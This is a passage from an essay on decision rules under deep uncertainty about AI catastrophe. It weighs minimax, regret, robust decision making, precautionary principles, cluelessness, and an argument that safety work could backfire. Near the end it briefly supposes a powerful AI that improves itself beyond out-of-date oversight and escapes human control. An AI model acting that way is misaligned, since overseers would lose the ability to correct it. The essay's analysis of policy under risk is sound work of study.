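A cautious government might compare the largest expected loss under each option and choose the option with the smaller one. It would delay, because that loss is 190 with delay and 200 without. This rule assumes the most pessimistic credible estimate should guide the decision, and the usual objection is that it ignores all the others. If every adviser thought the risk was probably 0.1 per cent but none could rule out 11 per cent, the government would still delay, because the largest expected loss would be 109 with delay and 110 without. One alarmed adviser could determine the decision by raising the highest estimate.

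Minimax regret uses both ends of the range. The government assumes that what matters is how far a choice could fall short of the best one, so it picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. It would again delay, but only narrowly, because the maximum regret is 9.9 for delaying and 10 for not delaying. If the top of the range were 19 per cent instead of 20, it would not delay.

The more serious objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option ranks last. Suppose the government could also subsidise faster development, which would bring 2 units of benefit and raise the risk by a twentieth. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the subsidy is the best choice, and delay has a regret of 11.85 compared with it. The largest regret from leaving development alone is still 10. Under minimax regret, the government should now leave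 development alone instead of delaying it, although the subsidy itself ranks last, with a possible regret of 18.

A third rule permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Delaying is best at 20 per cent and not delaying is best at 0.1 per cent, so the government may do either. The rule assumes that when the evidence doesn't favour one probability over another, nobody can fault a choice that is best for one of them.

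People usually object that this gives no guidance. It can also permit a series of choices that is bad at every probability. Suppose the safety work planned for the delay achieves nothing unless it runs for the full year. The government is permitted to start the delay. After six months it has spent 5 units and would have to spend 5 more to finish. Finishing isn't worthwhile if the risk is 0.1 per cent, so the government is also permitted to stop. If it stops, it has spent 5 units for nothing and would have done better never to start, whatever the risk. Defenders answer that a government should choose a plan for the whole year and keep to it, but it can't easily make its successors keep to it.

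So the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of probability. But all three rules give the same answer as expected value when the break-even probability lies outside the range. A precaution that also removed a tenth of the risk but cost only 0.05 units would break even at 0.05 per cent, which is below the range, so the government should take it under all three rules.

### Plans that can be revised

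*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method that starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a computer model of the plan on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in most cases, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

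The research institute RAND used the method in 2007 for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on more groundwater and much more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030. It counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate.

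The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases. Costs were high when three things happened together: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, less of that water reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

RAND then tried adding a regular review to the same plan. Every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown past a set limit. The failures fell to about 30. The agency adopted this version with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25. Nearly all the improvement came from the commitment to check and correct, which didn't require the agency to do anything different at the start. Even customers who doubted climate change could support the result.

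The method can also show which uncertainties matter most. In 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, RAND varied 17 inputs to see when the programme would save taxpayers money. The two most important were the probability of an attack causing more than 40 billion dollars in losses and the amount Congress would pay uninsured owners. The programme saved money over a wide range of values for both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. RAND had in effect extended the break-even probability, which is a single point for one unknown, to a break-even line for two.

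Sometimes a few measures help in almost every case. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists such measures for water supply, including conservation in cities, conservation on farms and removing salt from groundwater. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be repairing software flaws, since it helps whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI.

Failing in 25 cases out of 200 doesn't mean a 12.5 per cent chance of failure, though, because the analysts chose the cases and could have included more dry ones. They also had a model of how water moves through the region, whereas nobody has a similarly trustworthy model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

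Acting in stages still applies here. Suppose the government pays 2 units for a review that will reveal whether the risk is near 0.1 per cent or near 20 per cent, and delays only if it is high. The government loses the 2 units if the risk is low, and comes out 8 units ahead if it is high, because the delay then gains 10. Either way, it does only 2 units worse than the best choice for that level of risk. Delaying at once could do as much as 9.9 units worse than the best choice, and never delaying as much as 10.

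No such review exists. In the 2023 study of forecasters who disagreed about AI, the answer to even one of the best questions they could find would barely have narrowed their disagreement. But the review needn't be perfect. One that never raised a false alarm but detected a high risk only half the time would give a largest regret of 7, still below 9.9. A harder requirement is that the delay must still be possible after the review. The water agency can build another recycling plant in five years, but a company can't recall a model it has released, and the catastrophe might come before the review ends.

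### Gardiner's conditions for precaution

A precautionary principle tells people to act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it. In this loose form it would justify almost anything, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set limits on it in 2006. He started from John Rawls's maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. As de Jong summarises them, Gardiner's conditions for using the principle are:

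1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner also restricts the principle to "realistic outcomes", as Hopster notes, so the mugger's threat wouldn't trigger it. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that many people deny there could be one consistent precautionary principle for everything, but that support is growing for a version limited to catastrophes.

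De Jong applies the three conditions to the quantum threat. She considers the first and third met, because nobody has a reliable probability that a CRQC will exist by a given date and the sudden failure of public-key encryption could be catastrophic. She has doubts about the second, because the wish to avoid a loss is a reason both to replace the encryption, in case a CRQC arrives, and to keep it, in case none arrives and the effort is wasted. She asks how anyone can escape paralysis if replacement is very expensive and the threat very uncertain.

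She answers that the two losses differ in kind. The cost of replacement would be acceptable at least if a CRQC arrives, while broken encryption would not be acceptable in any scenario. She concludes that a false alarm is better than a missed threat and that the second condition is met after all.

This argument proves too much. In a false alarm the CRQC does not arrive, so it doesn't help that the cost would have been acceptable if it had arrived. The same reasoning would allow a country to spend half its income on new encryption, provided that a successful attack would have been worse. De Jong's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that replacing encryption is affordable. An organisation that replaces it unnecessarily loses some money and staff time, but it can absorb that loss.

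AI easily meets the first condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using extinction forecasts could serve as an argument that it does. Extinction also meets the third condition.

A long delay fails the second condition if AI would otherwise bring large benefits. People dying of a disease that AI might cure care a great deal about the possible gain. A delay also doesn't guarantee a minimum, because the catastrophe could still happen afterwards. In the government's case, the worst outcome without a delay is a loss of 1,000 units from the catastrophe. With a delay, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,010, because waiting adds a loss of 10. Applying Rawls's rule literally therefore means not delaying. Replacing encryption comes much closer to guaranteeing a minimum, at least for future messages.

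Safety research better meets the second condition because it doesn't have to postpone any cures. But it can't guarantee survival either, so its supporters still have to say how much of the risk it removes.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds that the answer depends on how many decisions the principle covers at once. If a government judges each AI system separately, the principle will probably favour building it, since one more system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits. The principle will probably favour caution if the government judges the whole series together. Vredenburgh thinks the principle doesn't determine which view is correct, and given the record on climate change, she doubts that politicians will consider the whole series. A government could set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the systems, but it would then need the risk estimates that the principle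 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Risks on both sides

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein makes his best-known objection to the precautionary principle, which is that it can forbid everything. A regulator who withholds a new drug until it is proven safe protects patients from any harm the drug might do but leaves their disease untreated. If a possible serious harm is enough to rule out an action, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor withhold it. De Jong's worry about paralysis is a mild form of the same problem.

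With AI, both pressing ahead and delaying could be catastrophic. A government that presses ahead might lose control of the technology, and one that delays might lack an AI-designed vaccine in an engineered pandemic. Gardiner's conditions avoid paralysis in simple cases because they apply only when caution guarantees an acceptable outcome. They don't apply when both options could end in disaster, so the precautionary principle gives no answer in those cases.

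Sunstein prefers a narrower principle against catastrophes that also counts the cost of each precaution and any new dangers it creates. This seems sensible, but a government would have to compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting, and it can hardly do that without some idea of how likely each is.

### Not knowing whether a precaution helps

Sunstein's regulator at least knows what might go wrong on each side. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about most consequences of our actions. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. If the total of an act's consequences determines whether it is right, it seems that nobody could ever know whether an act was right. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

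Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many such cases are harmless. The bandit has no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great benefactor, so the two possibilities cancel out and he can go by what he knows. Greaves thinks the difficulty comes when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Alignment research is such a case. It might prevent a catastrophe, but Nielsen argues that earlier alignment work made AI more profitable and so sped up the race.

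Being clueless in this sense differs from giving each side 50 per cent. The online post *I can’t conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns ‘cancel out’* explains the difference using the question of whether aliens would make better use of space than humanity. The writer's credence is too imprecise to give an expected value for reducing existential risk, whereas a credence of exactly 50 per cent would give one.

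In the break-even rule, this is uncertainty about whether r is positive. Suppose the year's delay might remove a tenth of the risk, as before, or might raise it by a twentieth, and the government has no probability for either. The largest expected loss is now 220 units from delaying and 200 from not delaying. The largest regret is 20 from delaying and 10 from not delaying. Both cautious rules, which had favoured the delay, now oppose it. Even if the delay can't raise the risk, the largest expected losses are equal at 200 if it might remove only a twentieth of the risk.

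The two rules give different results for cheap safety research. Suppose a project costs 0.05 units and might remove a tenth of the risk, but might also achieve nothing. Comparing the largest expected losses rules it out, because the largest loss is 200.05 with the project and 200 without it. Minimax regret allows it, because skipping the project could mean a regret of 19.95, compared with 0.05 for doing it. That rule would reject the project only if it might raise the risk by about as much as it might lower it. Both rules depend heavily on which possibilities people list. Leaving the research undone could also raise the risk, and someone who listed the ways that could happen might get the opposite result.

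Greaves and William MacAskill address imprecision in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They think that every credence in any reasonable set implies that work against AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per 100 dollars, or one life per 100,000 dollars. If that were true, it would fully answer the problem, because every member of the committee would favour the work. But anyone who takes Nielsen's worry seriously has a committee with at least one member who thinks some of this work increases deaths, so the claim is more plausible for carefully chosen projects than for the field as a whole.

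### Could safety work make the disaster worse?

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) makes the boldest argument that r is negative. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks you for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. If you refuse, she will fall soon and break a few bones. If you give it to her, she will fall later from higher up and may die, so you shouldn't.

The argument applies this to AI in four premises. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety work lets AI become more powerful before that failure. And we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't do the safety work. Cappelen and his co-authors use "failure" to mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the first premise doesn't require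 extinction to be certain.

An illustrative calculation shows what a defender of safety work would have to claim. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people and the number doubles every year as AI grows more powerful. Without safety work the first failure comes after three years and kills 80,000. With it, there is a probability s that no failure ever happens, and otherwise the failure comes after six years and kills 640,000. Safety work reduces the expected deaths if

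**(1 − s) × 640,000 < 80,000**

which requires s to be above 87.5 per cent.

An optimist believes that safety can improve fast enough to meet such a standard. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because safety depends on fallible programmers and regulators, and because the last improvements are the hardest, just as a bullseye a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard to hit. Causing damage takes no such precision. Using AI for defence wouldn't remove the danger, since a catastrophe could happen during one brief period when attack outpaced defence.

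The dartboard is an illustration, not evidence about AI, and the example of aviation supports the opposite conclusion. The paper says maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but it accepts that the benefits of flying clearly outweigh this.

Others propose limiting the harm if safety work fails. If safety work also halved the harm from a failure, s would need to exceed only 75 per cent. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that measures to limit damage rely on the same fallible people, and that some damage, such as a death, can't be undone. They don't object to ordinary remedies, such as antivirals against a virus that an AI system is known to be about to release.

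Another reply is that later failures matter too, and people might learn from the first how to prevent them. The paper's answer is that if helping is wrong on one climb, the same reasoning makes it wrong on every climb. This assumes that the climbs don't affect each other, but a serious enough accident might lead governments to stop the climbing altogether. Cappelen and his co-authors find that hope naive, though they admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

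The argument is most convincing against work that makes a system seem safe enough to release without making it much safer. It is weaker against work that prevents failures outright, because its premise that a failure is certain excludes that possibility. Inchul Yum made a related argument in 2024 that progress on alignment is probably bad for safety overall, because an obedient system is also easier for criminals to control. Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* gives reasons to be sceptical of that too.

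The climber argument also gives little reason to oppose the government's delay, which leaves the climber where she is for a year. Grossi describes a different way a delay could go wrong. A warning persuades people to ban research on powerful AI, and funding dries up. A powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, when the methods for overseeing it are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where accidents such as Chernobyl arguably held back research into safer reactors and left countries running older ones. A government could reduce this danger by continuing to fund oversight research while AI development was paused.
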